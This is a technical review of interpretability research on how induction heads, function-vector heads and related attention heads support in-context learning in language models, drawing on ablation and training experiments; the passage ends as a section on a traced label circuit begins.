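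The comparison somewhat favours FV heads. The FV score already measures how much a head helps with example-based prompts, so we would expect heads chosen by it to matter more on those prompts. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing guards against heads that only suit particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage. It is more surprising that induction heads mattered no more than random ones in the larger models.

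In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations with exclusion on three newly trained models of the 3-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The "grown" model started with four layers and gained more during training by duplicating existing ones, and the "looped" model applied one block of layers twice in each pass. In all three, removing FV heads reduced performance on example-based prompts more than removing induction heads did.

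But when Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network, so duplication had spread early induction heads through the model. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how it acquired its layers, not only on its size.

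### Why the token-loss difference points to induction heads

Olsson and colleagues based their argument for induction heads on the token-loss difference, a model's improvement between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt measured it on 10,000 texts, again with exclusion, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either type of head had little more effect than removing random heads. Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal in all three of their models.

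Kapl and colleagues also measured the increase in loss at each position in the text, which helps explain the reversal. After the first few tokens, removing FV heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount. Removing induction heads raised it less early on, but the increase grew with position.

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 nats at the 500th. Its token-loss difference is then 0.4 nats.

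| Invented model | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Without FV heads | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 3.05 | 2.75 | 0.30 |

Removing the FV heads raises the loss more than removing the induction heads does at both positions, but the increase is the same at each, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The result is similar in the ordinary model of Kapl and colleagues, where FV heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens, yet removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

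The results of Olsson and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt. Induction heads can account for much of the improvement in a model's predictions over a long text while contributing little to naming Egypt's capital after ten examples of countries and their capitals.

### Why Crosbie and Shutova found that induction heads matter

The choice of measure can't explain every disagreement. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 had large effects on accuracy, which they measured directly on example-based prompts.

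In some of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the model has to recognise a pattern. In the repetition task, four letters such as "X H X H" get the label "Foo" and four random letters get "Bar". In the recursion task, sequences such as "V D D D" get "Foo". In a third task, a fruit followed by an animal gets "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession gets "Bar". They removed the 1 percent of heads with the highest induction scores, about ten heads in Llama-3-8B, and compared this with removing random heads from the same layers. They also tried attention knockout, which leaves a head in place but blocks its attention to tokens that came after tokens similar to the current one. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy after ten examples, where guessing would score about 50 percent.

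| Task | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 86.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |

Removing 3 percent of heads reduced repetition and recursion to near chance and word pairs to 69.4 percent. In InternLM2, removing 1 percent had smaller but still clear effects. Repetition fell from 88.1 to 73.4 percent, whereas removing random heads reduced it to 86.9 percent.

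Removing induction heads also weakened performance on ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on these tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether a sentence was subjective, removing 1 percent of its heads cut this improvement by 63.8 percent if they were induction heads and by 11.8 percent if they were chosen at random. On film-review sentiment, removing induction heads made accuracy with ten examples lower than accuracy with none.

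Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations of this kind also removed heads with FV-like behaviour. This is possible for Crosbie and Shutova's ablation, because they chose heads by induction score alone. But it may explain only part of the disagreement. If the top induction and FV heads overlap as little in Llama-3-8B as in the twelve models Yin and Steinhardt studied, only one or two of the ten removed heads would be among the top FV heads.

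The tasks may matter more than the choice of heads. When the labels are "Foo" and "Bar", the right answer always appears in the prompt several times, and the model only has to find an example of the same kind and copy its label. For many of the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used, such as naming capitals, the model has to produce a word that the examples don't contain. Induction heads could be important for the first kind of task and unnecessary for the second. Running ablations with exclusion on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from the choice of heads.

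The knockout result doesn't distinguish between the two mechanisms on these prompts. Blocking one attention pattern did nearly as much harm as removing the heads, which is what we would expect if copying itself were responsible. But the blocked pattern includes attention from the final colon to the labels after earlier colons, and an FV head that could no longer read those labels would probably fail too.

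### How the two kinds of head develop

Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved during training, so researchers can follow individual heads as they develop. Yin and Steinhardt measured both scores at eight points during the 143,000 training steps of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. These timings are approximate because there were only eight measurements, but the order was the same in every model. Kapl and colleagues also found that FV heads emerged later than induction heads.

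Many heads that ended training as FV heads had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of the heads that stayed induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their FV scores rose. Other FV heads had low induction scores throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction, since those that ended training as induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

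Accuracy on example-based prompts began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, well before the FV scores rose, and kept improving for the rest of training. FV heads, at least as identified by this score, are therefore unlikely to explain the first improvement.

### Precursors or heads with mixed functions

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about these histories. In the precursor conjecture, induction heads are an early version of FV heads. The model learns the simpler induction mechanism first, which helps it learn the more complex FV mechanism, and some heads then switch from induction to FV. This fits the findings that induction heads appear earlier in training, that heads change from induction to FV but not the reverse, and that FV heads sit in deeper layers. It doesn't explain the FV heads that never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt prefer this conjecture,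 but even in the conference version they say it is speculation that induction helps FV heads form.

In the mixed-function conjecture, an FV head combines induction with something else. A head that starts attending to other tokens has less attention left for the token that induction requires, so its induction score would fall even if it kept doing induction. This would explain the correlation between the scores without any head switching mechanisms.

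Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still does a lot of damage, which is hard to explain if FV heads depend on induction. The objection is weaker than it looks because their test excludes only the top 2 percent of heads by induction score. An FV head at the 93rd percentile for induction therefore counts as a non-induction head.

However, a head can rank high on induction without doing much of it. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 percent of heads in Llama-3-8B had an induction score of 0.3 or more. If scores in other models fall off as steeply, a head at the 93rd percentile may do very little induction. The ablations leave the mixed-function conjecture open. A better test would use tasks where copying a label can't give the answer, block only the induction pattern inside FV heads, and check whether the heads' outputs still work as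 a function vector.

Both conjectures could also be right, for different heads. But only the precursor conjecture suggests that learning to copy is a necessary stage, and researchers can test this by changing how a model is trained.

### Training a model that is discouraged from copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models on ordinary text but removed the reward for copying. Their method, called Hapax, ignores the model's loss at any token that an induction head could have predicted. In symbols, the token xⱼ doesn't count if, at some earlier position i in the same text,

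xᵢ₋₁ = xⱼ₋₁ and xᵢ = xⱼ

If "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred, for example, the model still reads the second "Mrs Dursley" but is not rewarded for predicting its "Dursley". The method also penalizes copying, because at every position that counts, copying what followed earlier occurrences of the preceding token gives the wrong answer. If "Potter" follows the next "Mrs", that token counts, and a model that predicted "Dursley" is penalized.

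Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way, masking 31.7 percent of the tokens, and a normal one for comparison. Both used the Pythia architecture and about 42 billion tokens of text. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the normal model's. To check that the loss of training signal wasn't responsible, they trained a third model with the same number of tokens masked at random. At step 5,000, it repeated random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the normal model and 13.3 percent for Hapax.

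The Hapax model also had fewer and weaker induction heads. Only one of its heads had an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the normal model. Six of the ten Hapax heads with the highest scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to instead of raising it.

Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer, such as naming capitals, forming past tenses and translating words, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can succeed by copying it. They therefore also ran a version in which none of the examples had the same answer as the query. The table also includes a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters.

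| Model | Ordinary examples | No example shares the query's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1 billion parameters | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| Hapax, 1 billion | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Normal, 2.8 billion | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| Hapax, 2.8 billion | 25.2% | 30.3% |

The Hapax models did about as well as the normal ones on ordinary examples, and better when copying could not help. The size of this advantage is partly misleading, because training also taught the Hapax models to avoid repetition. Sentiment has only two possible labels, so when the right one is excluded from the examples, all five carry the other. A model that avoids repetition can then favor the right answer without understanding the review. This seems to explain why the larger Hapax model's accuracy on sentiment rose from 28.8 percent with ordinary examples to 86.7 percent with the right label excluded.

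Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison, and the smaller Hapax model also did better on several of those. With ordinary examples, it scored 78.2 percent on past tenses, compared with 55.3 percent for the normal model, and 42.3 percent on capitals, compared with 29.6 percent. Discouraging copying evidently didn't stop the model from learning to use examples. FV heads also formed in the Hapax model, and ablating them harmed its answers more than ablating heads with high induction scores did.

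Timing is another problem for the precursor conjecture. If the sudden appearance of induction heads set off the later ability, preventing that appearance should delay the ability. Şahin and colleagues did two extra training runs and found that, when the right answer was missing from the examples, both the normal and the Hapax models scored below 3 percent until about step 3,000, then improved together. By then the normal models' token-loss difference had already peaked, while in the Hapax models it stayed near zero and later became negative. When they computed this difference only on tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden jump disappeared from the normal model as well.

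The experiment weakened induction without eliminating it, so a milder version of the precursor conjecture could still be true, in which a little prefix matching is enough to start an FV head. A stricter version of Hapax also ignored tokens that merely resembled an earlier continuation, which masked 52.5 percent of the text. This model was 89 percent less accurate than the normal model at repeating random sequences, and it averaged only 10.9 percent on the 34 tasks with ordinary examples. It still scored 29.1 percent on capitals, about the same as the normal model. The lower average could mean that some tasks need induction, or that the model lost too much of its training signal.

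Other attempts to remove induction entirely failed. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by reading from a neighbouring position. In a model with 160 million parameters, they reset the weights of any head whose induction score passed 0.3, and the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as a normal one.

### Adding practice at copying

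The opposite approach is to train a model on extra copying, which should help if a shortage of induction heads holds back learning from examples. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial snippets. Each snippet had 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions reversed the second copy or mixed forward and reversed copies. Every model of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

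Training with snippets did little to improve performance. On 14 standard benchmarks with a few examples per prompt, the best 1-billion-parameter model trained with snippets averaged 24.3 percent, and the one trained only on natural text averaged 24.2 percent. On 19 of the tasks Todd and colleagues had used, the snippets made little difference at the two smaller model sizes, and the model trained only on natural text was clearly better at 1 billion parameters. Models trained with snippets were also worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

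In the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced induction heads in earlier layers but did not improve the use of examples. This is evidence against the idea that more induction is enough to improve it. The 1-billion-parameter models are a less useful test because the extra copying practice did not produce more induction, and the natural-only model had the stronger induction heads.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer and compared this with ablating random heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the 19 tasks.

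| Model size | Natural text only: induction heads / random heads | With forward-copy snippets: induction heads / random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% / +17.0% | −4.9% / +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% / −4.2% | −10.3% / +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% / −4.0% | −14.5% / −2.6% |

Models trained only on natural text lost the most when their induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, while the snippets produce more redundant ones. But removing random heads from the smallest natural-only model improved its score by 17 percent, which shows how noisy the scores are. The ablation also removes at least one head from every layer, including layers with no real induction heads. Unlike ablation with exclusion, it doesn't spare FV heads, so some of the damage may come from removing them.

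This experiment is weaker evidence about the precursor conjecture than Hapax is, because a precursor can be necessary even if adding more of it doesn't help. Sabry and Belz also examined the models only at the end of training, so they would have missed an ability that appeared sooner but finished at the same level.

### An earlier component that both may use

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, and FV heads may too. In "Japan: Tokyo", the task is the relation between the two words, so the vector at "Tokyo" is more useful to an FV head if it also carries information about what came before. When Şahin and colleagues ablated the two strongest previous-token heads in their normal model, its accuracy on example-based prompts fell almost to zero. The same ablation did less damage in the Hapax model and less still in the stricter version.

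Induction heads and future FV heads may use the same previous-token information, which could explain why future FV heads have high induction scores early in training even if induction is not a stage they need. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer containing a previous-token head from a partly trained model and patched it into an untrained model with random weights. The highest induction score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads therefore start with a slight tendency towards prefix matching, which appears as soon as previous-token information is available. A head could raise its induction score this way and later become an FV head for unrelated reasons.

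The near-total loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing previous-token heads might damage a normal model's handling of almost any text.

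## Induction-like heads in tasks that copying cannot solve

An induction head can only raise the probability of tokens that are in the prompt. Suppose a prompt shows eight film reviews, all labelled "positive", and then a scathing one. Copying a label would give the wrong answer, yet models sometimes answer "negative".

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, measured how often this happens. They used six classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story, and counted an answer as right only if the correct label was the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary. The table gives average accuracy.

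| Model | No examples | Eight examples | Eight examples, right label absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0% | 71.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.7% | 77.6% | 21.7% |

On average, accuracy falls steeply when the right label is missing from the examples, but stays higher than with no examples at all. Results vary widely between datasets. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.2-1B scored 44.9 percent with the right label absent and zero without examples, while on sentences from financial news it scored about 1 percent or less in both cases. So on at least some tasks, examples give the model something besides a token to copy.

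### Removing information instead of copying it

Cho and colleagues propose that the vector at the last token contains information about many possible answers, and that examples work largely by removing what the task doesn't need. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", for instance, a model may answer "President" when the task was to name the person's gender.

They first tried to do the stripping themselves. They inserted a filter into the residual stream at the last token of prompts without examples, and trained only the filter to produce the right labels. The filter squeezes the vector h through a small number of dimensions r:

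h → hW₁W₂

W₁ maps the model's dimensions (2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B) down to r, and W₂ maps the result back up. Filters that kept less than 1 percent of the dimensions raised accuracy from near zero to a high level. Cho and colleagues then retrained a sentiment filter to answer "A" or "B" instead of "positive" or "negative". Retraining only W₂ gave 84 percent accuracy, and retraining only W₁ gave zero. W₁ therefore seems to select the relevant information, while W₂ determines which words express it. So the filter does more than remove information, and its success doesn't show that removal alone would be enough.

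To test whether examples have a similar effect in an ordinary run, without a filter, Cho and colleagues measured how much of the variation between prompts, at the last token, would survive the trained filter. In later layers this share rose as they added examples, and it closely tracked accuracy. They then ablated heads one at a time to find "denoising heads", those whose removal lowered the share by more than 5 percent. These are rarely induction heads, and the ones the researchers examined attend mostly to the query rather than to the labels in the examples.

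| Model | Right label | Intact | Denoising heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Present | 73.4% | 56.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Absent | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Present | 80.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Absent | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Present | 78.9% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Absent | 48.7% | 37.5% | 46.3% |

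Llama-3.2-1B kept almost none of its accuracy when the label was absent, while the other two models kept about a third and about three quarters of theirs. Cho and colleagues searched only some of the layers (7 of 32 in Llama-3-8B), so they may have missed denoising heads elsewhere, or these two models may have another way to find a missing label.

Cho and colleagues also point out a limit of their account. Classification maps many inputs to a few labels, so a model can discard some information about the input. But each country has its own capital, so nothing about "Egypt" is superfluous in the same sense. When they trained filters on capitals, none did better than the model without a filter, although filters did help on a task that maps people to professions. Removing information therefore probably doesn't explain how a model gets from "Egypt:" to "Cairo".

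Cho and colleagues also replaced the examples with an instruction. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 1.0 to 13.3 percent, or to 24.1 percent when the instruction listed the labels, but the measures of information removal changed little. They conclude that instructions work by a different mechanism. This may be right, but the instructions worked far less well than the examples, and the measures might have changed little because the instructions had only a weak effect on the answers. A fairer comparison would use a model that performs equally well with instructions and examples.

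### Copying a word's meaning

Literal copying cannot solve translation either, since a French word and its English equivalent usually share no tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models have two sets of induction heads that work in parallel. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. The name comes from a theory in psychology that people read by two routes, either turning letters into sounds or recognising whole words.

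To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues use words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the string and stop after the "w".
2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing the first half with other random tokens, so that it no longer contains "waxwing".
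3. Take one head's output from the intact prompt, at the token just before the final "w", and patch it into the corrupted prompt at the same place.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the "w".

A head that carried only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". Feucht and colleagues average the rise over 1,024 words and names to get the head's concept copying score. For the token copying score, they replace the word with random tokens and measure the probability of the first random token.

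Single heads have tiny effects on this test. The best concept head in Llama-2-7B raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, and its score is about ten times the next head's. The ranking is still informative, because heads' token and concept scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models tested, and the top heads of each type attend to different tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token and concept heads attend to its last, where models tend to store a word's meaning.

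Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated each set of heads. Their prompts contained a list of ten words and a second list for the model to complete, with the same words, their translations, or their synonyms or antonyms. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
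| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |

The models can still copy English words after either ablation because either route can do it. With 32 token heads removed, the models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-2-7B kept the gist of a literary sentence but dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and reordered the rest. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

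The separation is weaker in some models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, and in OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads damaged the copying of random tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of induction may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Some of OLMo's concept heads also had high token copying scores earlier in training, much as some FV heads start out with high induction scores.

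Concept heads and FV heads overlap at the very top. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also the highest-scoring FV head by a large margin. Across all heads, the correlation between the two scores is positive but weak, and patching shows that the two sets do different jobs. Feucht and colleagues took translation prompts with five examples each and patched heads from one prompt into another:

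- They patched the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word. Llama-2-7B then gave the Chinese word for "child".
- They patched the top FV heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt. The model then translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

Concept heads therefore carry information about which word to express, and FV heads about what to do with it. Llama-2-7B's top-scoring head belongs to both sets, so the difference between the two results must come mainly from the other heads.

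### Finding the labels and choosing among them

Classification involves a similar division, because the model has to work out which labels the prompt allows and then pick the right one. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads behind these two steps. The steps correspond to task recognition and task learning, which Pan, Gao and colleagues had separated by changing the labels.

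Their scores are based on the direction of a head's output. Each label has a vector in the unembedding matrix, and an output that points along that vector raises the label's score. Let a be the head's output at the last token, and P the projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors. The two scores are:

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average over wrong labels of a · (u_right − u_wrong) / ‖Pa‖

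The recognition score is large if the head writes a lot in the directions of the labels, whichever labels it promotes. The learning score is large if the head's output in those directions separates the right label from the wrong ones. Suppose two labels have perpendicular vectors of length 1. A head that adds 5 to the scores of both labels has a recognition score of √50, or about 7.1, and a learning score of 0. A head that adds 1 to the right label's score and subtracts 1 from the wrong one's has a recognition score of only 1.4, but its learning score is also 1.4, the highest possible in this case. Because of the division in the learning score, a head can score high on learning while writing very little.

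Yang, Cho and Inoue tested the top 3 percent of heads on each score in Llama-3-8B, using seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt. Ablating the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that matched any allowed label from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent, and accuracy also fell sharply. Ablating the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 percent but the share of allowed labels by only about 10 percent, so the model still usually gave an allowed label but more often chose the wrong one.

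They also scrambled the letters in the example texts, which kept the labels but left no mapping to learn. Removing learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing recognition heads still severely reduced performance. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the original recognition heads had little effect. This suggests that those heads are specific to particular label words and that other heads recognise the new ones. But recognition heads found on film reviews also mattered for several other datasets, including one with the labels "true" and "false", so they can't be entirely specific to the film-review labels.

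In steering tests, Yang, Cho and Inoue added the summed outputs of each group of heads to prompts without examples. In classification, the recognition heads' outputs restored accuracy to about the level that examples give, and the learning heads' outputs helped less. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, a language model rated the reviews higher when the steering used learning heads rather than recognition heads. Recognition heads have less to contribute there because a review is not chosen from a short list of allowed answers.

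Induction heads align much more with recognition than with learning. The top 10 percent of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20 percent for recognition but only at about the top 50 percent for learning, about the same as random heads. A head that copies the labels in a prompt makes all of them more likely, including the wrong ones. To favour the right one, the model must compare the query with the examples, and learning heads attend mainly to the query.

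Part of this alignment comes from the definition, though. Yang, Cho and Inoue score induction by how much attention the final colon gives to the labels after earlier colons, not by behaviour on repeated random tokens. FV heads also attend to the answers in the examples, so many of them would count as induction heads on this measure. The results show that heads which attend to labels tend to write labels, but not how many of those heads would copy a random sequence.

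### How the cutoff changes the description

Yang, Cho and Inoue write that induction heads and FV heads overlap strongly, and they cite Yin and Steinhardt, who concluded that the two sets are mostly distinct. The same data can support both descriptions, because few of the top FV heads are also top induction heads, but most still rank far above average for induction. Here is how that might look in an invented model with 1,000 heads:

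| Comparison | Shared heads | Share of the FV heads | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 FV heads and top 20 induction heads | 1 | 5% | 0.4 |
| Top 20 FV heads and top 100 induction heads | 13 | 65% | 2 |

Only one of the twenty FV heads counts as an induction head with a cutoff of 2 percent, but most of them do with a cutoff of 10 percent. Both cutoffs are valid. The strict one shows whether the best heads for one job are also the best for the other, while the loose one shows whether heads that are good at one job tend to be above average at the other.

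### Choosing which occurrence to copy

Copying can also fail when the answer is in the prompt, if the same token has been followed by different tokens. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences with this problem. For example, the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" might repeat in random order. Since "c" is followed by "a" in "b c a" but by "b" in "c b a", the model has to identify the current chunk to predict the next token. In a harder version, the chunks form larger chunks, and the model has to recognise the larger pattern to predict the first token of the next small chunk.

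Saanum and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models and identified induction heads with the standard test on repeated random tokens. Some of these heads, mostly in early layers, attended to all earlier continuations of the current token. Others, in later layers, learned over the course of the prompt to attend to the continuation from the right kind of chunk. This also happened in ordinary language. When a passage mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco and the context called for San Antonio, one of these adaptive heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco".

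They then set the output of all the induction heads to zero. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above it. Removing the same number of other heads had a small or negligible effect. Removing induction heads had a much bigger effect here than Yin and Steinhardt found for example-based prompts, probably because here, as in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the model can always copy the answer. The ablation didn't exclude FV heads, but there's no obvious reason why a model would need them for a sequence of random tokens.

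To investigate how an adaptive head selects which occurrence to use, Saanum and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on each head's output to detect whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. On the simpler sequences, the probes for several heads were more than 90 percent accurate. One of these "context matching heads" in the 1.5-billion-parameter model looked like an ordinary previous-token head. When they removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current one, but it attended to those in the right chunk hardly more than to the others.

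An induction head can become sensitive to context without operating differently. It matches on whatever earlier heads have written at each position, so if they write a summary of several preceding tokens instead of just one, it matches on all of them.

### Induction over roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which matching tokens does not help. Each prompt shows two examples of a rule and then an unfinished third. If the examples are "dog sun dog" and "cup tree cup", then "pen lake" should continue with "pen". If they are "dog sun sun" and "cup tree tree", it should continue with "lake". The examples share no words with each other or with the query, so they have only the pattern in common, ABA or ABB. Llama-3-70B was right 95 percent of the time.

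They propose that the model does this in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within an example and mark each one with its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads look at the roles that completed the earlier examples and predict the role that comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the query and copy it.

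To find the heads for the first two stages, they paired prompts in which the same word plays different roles. The third word is "dog" in both "dog sun dog" and "sun dog dog", but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. If patching a head's output from one prompt into the other makes the model follow the other rule, the head must carry the word's role and not just the word. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule and swapped the words in the query. In both cases, the score is how much patching changes the logit gap between the answer expected after patching and the original answer.

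Ablating the top-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. In the control, which ablated the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability reached zero only after nearly all the heads in the model were ablated. The roles aren't perfectly abstract, however, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head also kept some information about which words were involved.

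Symbolic induction heads seem to be more like function vector (FV) heads than ordinary induction heads. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82 with FV scores, but only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores. Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same, and that a function vector may be the result of induction over abstract variables. This would explain why FV heads attend to the answers in a prompt's examples without copying them.

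The two correlations aren't quite comparable because the symbolic and FV scores both measure how much patching a head at the last token changes the answer, whereas the prefix-matching score measures attention. The two causal scores might correlate better with each other than with an attention score even if all three identified related heads. A correlation over all heads can also depend on a few extreme ones. Researchers could resolve this by comparing the top heads directly or by using a causal score for literal copying, like that of Feucht and colleagues.

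Patching gives some further support for the link to function vectors. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the same three stages in three families of models. Adding scaled function vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86 percent and largely replaced the second stage. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* also reports that activations from this stage still work when patched between prompts that have no tokens in common, as expected if the activations carry roles.

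But a model can solve such a task without symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules, with one example per prompt. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. They stored the query's two words in separate parts of the residual stream, then rotated whichever word the rule required into the part that determines the output.

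Li and Webb also trained a network with no attention heads. To test whether it represented roles, they subtracted the average activation for one role and added the average for the other. In all five training runs, the network then gave the answer required by the opposite rule every time. So even strong evidence that a model represents abstract roles doesn't show that it uses induction, or any particular kind of head, to apply them.

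### One mechanism or a family resemblance

All these "induction heads" use something from earlier in the prompt to predict what comes next. They differ in where they attend, what they write and whether they also pass the standard test.

| Kind of head | Where it attends | What it writes | Relation to standard induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | The token after an earlier match in the right context | That token | A subset of them |
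| Token | The token after an earlier match | That token | Token copying and next-token attention correlate at 0.63 in Llama-2-7B |
| Concept | The end of the word after an earlier match | The word's meaning | Concept and token copying scores uncorrelated or negatively correlated |
| Symbolic | The last item of each example | The role that comes next | Scores correlate at 0.13 in Llama-3-70B |

Olsson and colleagues observed single heads doing both literal and looser matching. They suggested that a head may copy literally when it operates on the tokens themselves, and behave more abstractly when it operates on earlier layers' representations of them. If so, a single mechanism could produce many behaviours, depending on its input.

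Adaptive heads fit that description well, and the term "induction head" still refers to one mechanism when applied to them. They pass the standard test, and removing one earlier head made a context-sensitive induction head attend to continuations from any chunk.

Concept heads and symbolic heads are harder to describe as ordinary induction heads with more abstract input. If they were, the heads that do best at the abstract task should also be good at literal copying, and most aren't. Llama-2-7B does have a few heads that attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and the apparent fusion in Pythia suggests that the degree of separation depends on training. But in the Llama models, token heads and concept heads are mostly separate components that perform similar, induction-like computations. Removing the token heads leaves translation almost intact, so an ablation result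 for one kind of head can't be assumed to hold for the other.

The same caution applies to new kinds of head, such as those Gao and Gao describe, which match sentences by class. Such a head's attention may look like induction whether or not the head also copies random tokens, and only the copying bears on whether the two abilities share a circuit.

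## A traced circuit for learning arbitrary labels from examples

When a prompt labels reviews "foo" or "bar", a new review may share no words with the earlier ones in its class, so matching tokens can't determine its label. Gao and Gao traced how three base models choose the right one: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A typical prompt lists twelve sentences, each followed by an arrow and its label, and then ends with a new one, such as "I would not go back to that place ->". They describe the computation as follows:

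1. In the middle layers, writer heads copy the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the label that follows it.
2. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence.
3. In the upper layers, reader heads attend from the final arrow to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels.
4. A signal called the gate directs the readers' attention to the labels if some label in the prompt has occurred more than once.
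5. Suppressing heads, which the paper calls brakes, write against the most recent label.

Gao and Gao measure each step by its effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the other. Some of their prompts used nonsense such as "kludom trolom blidom" in place of reviews, so the intact margin differs between experiments. The numbers below are for Qwen3-4B unless otherwise noted.

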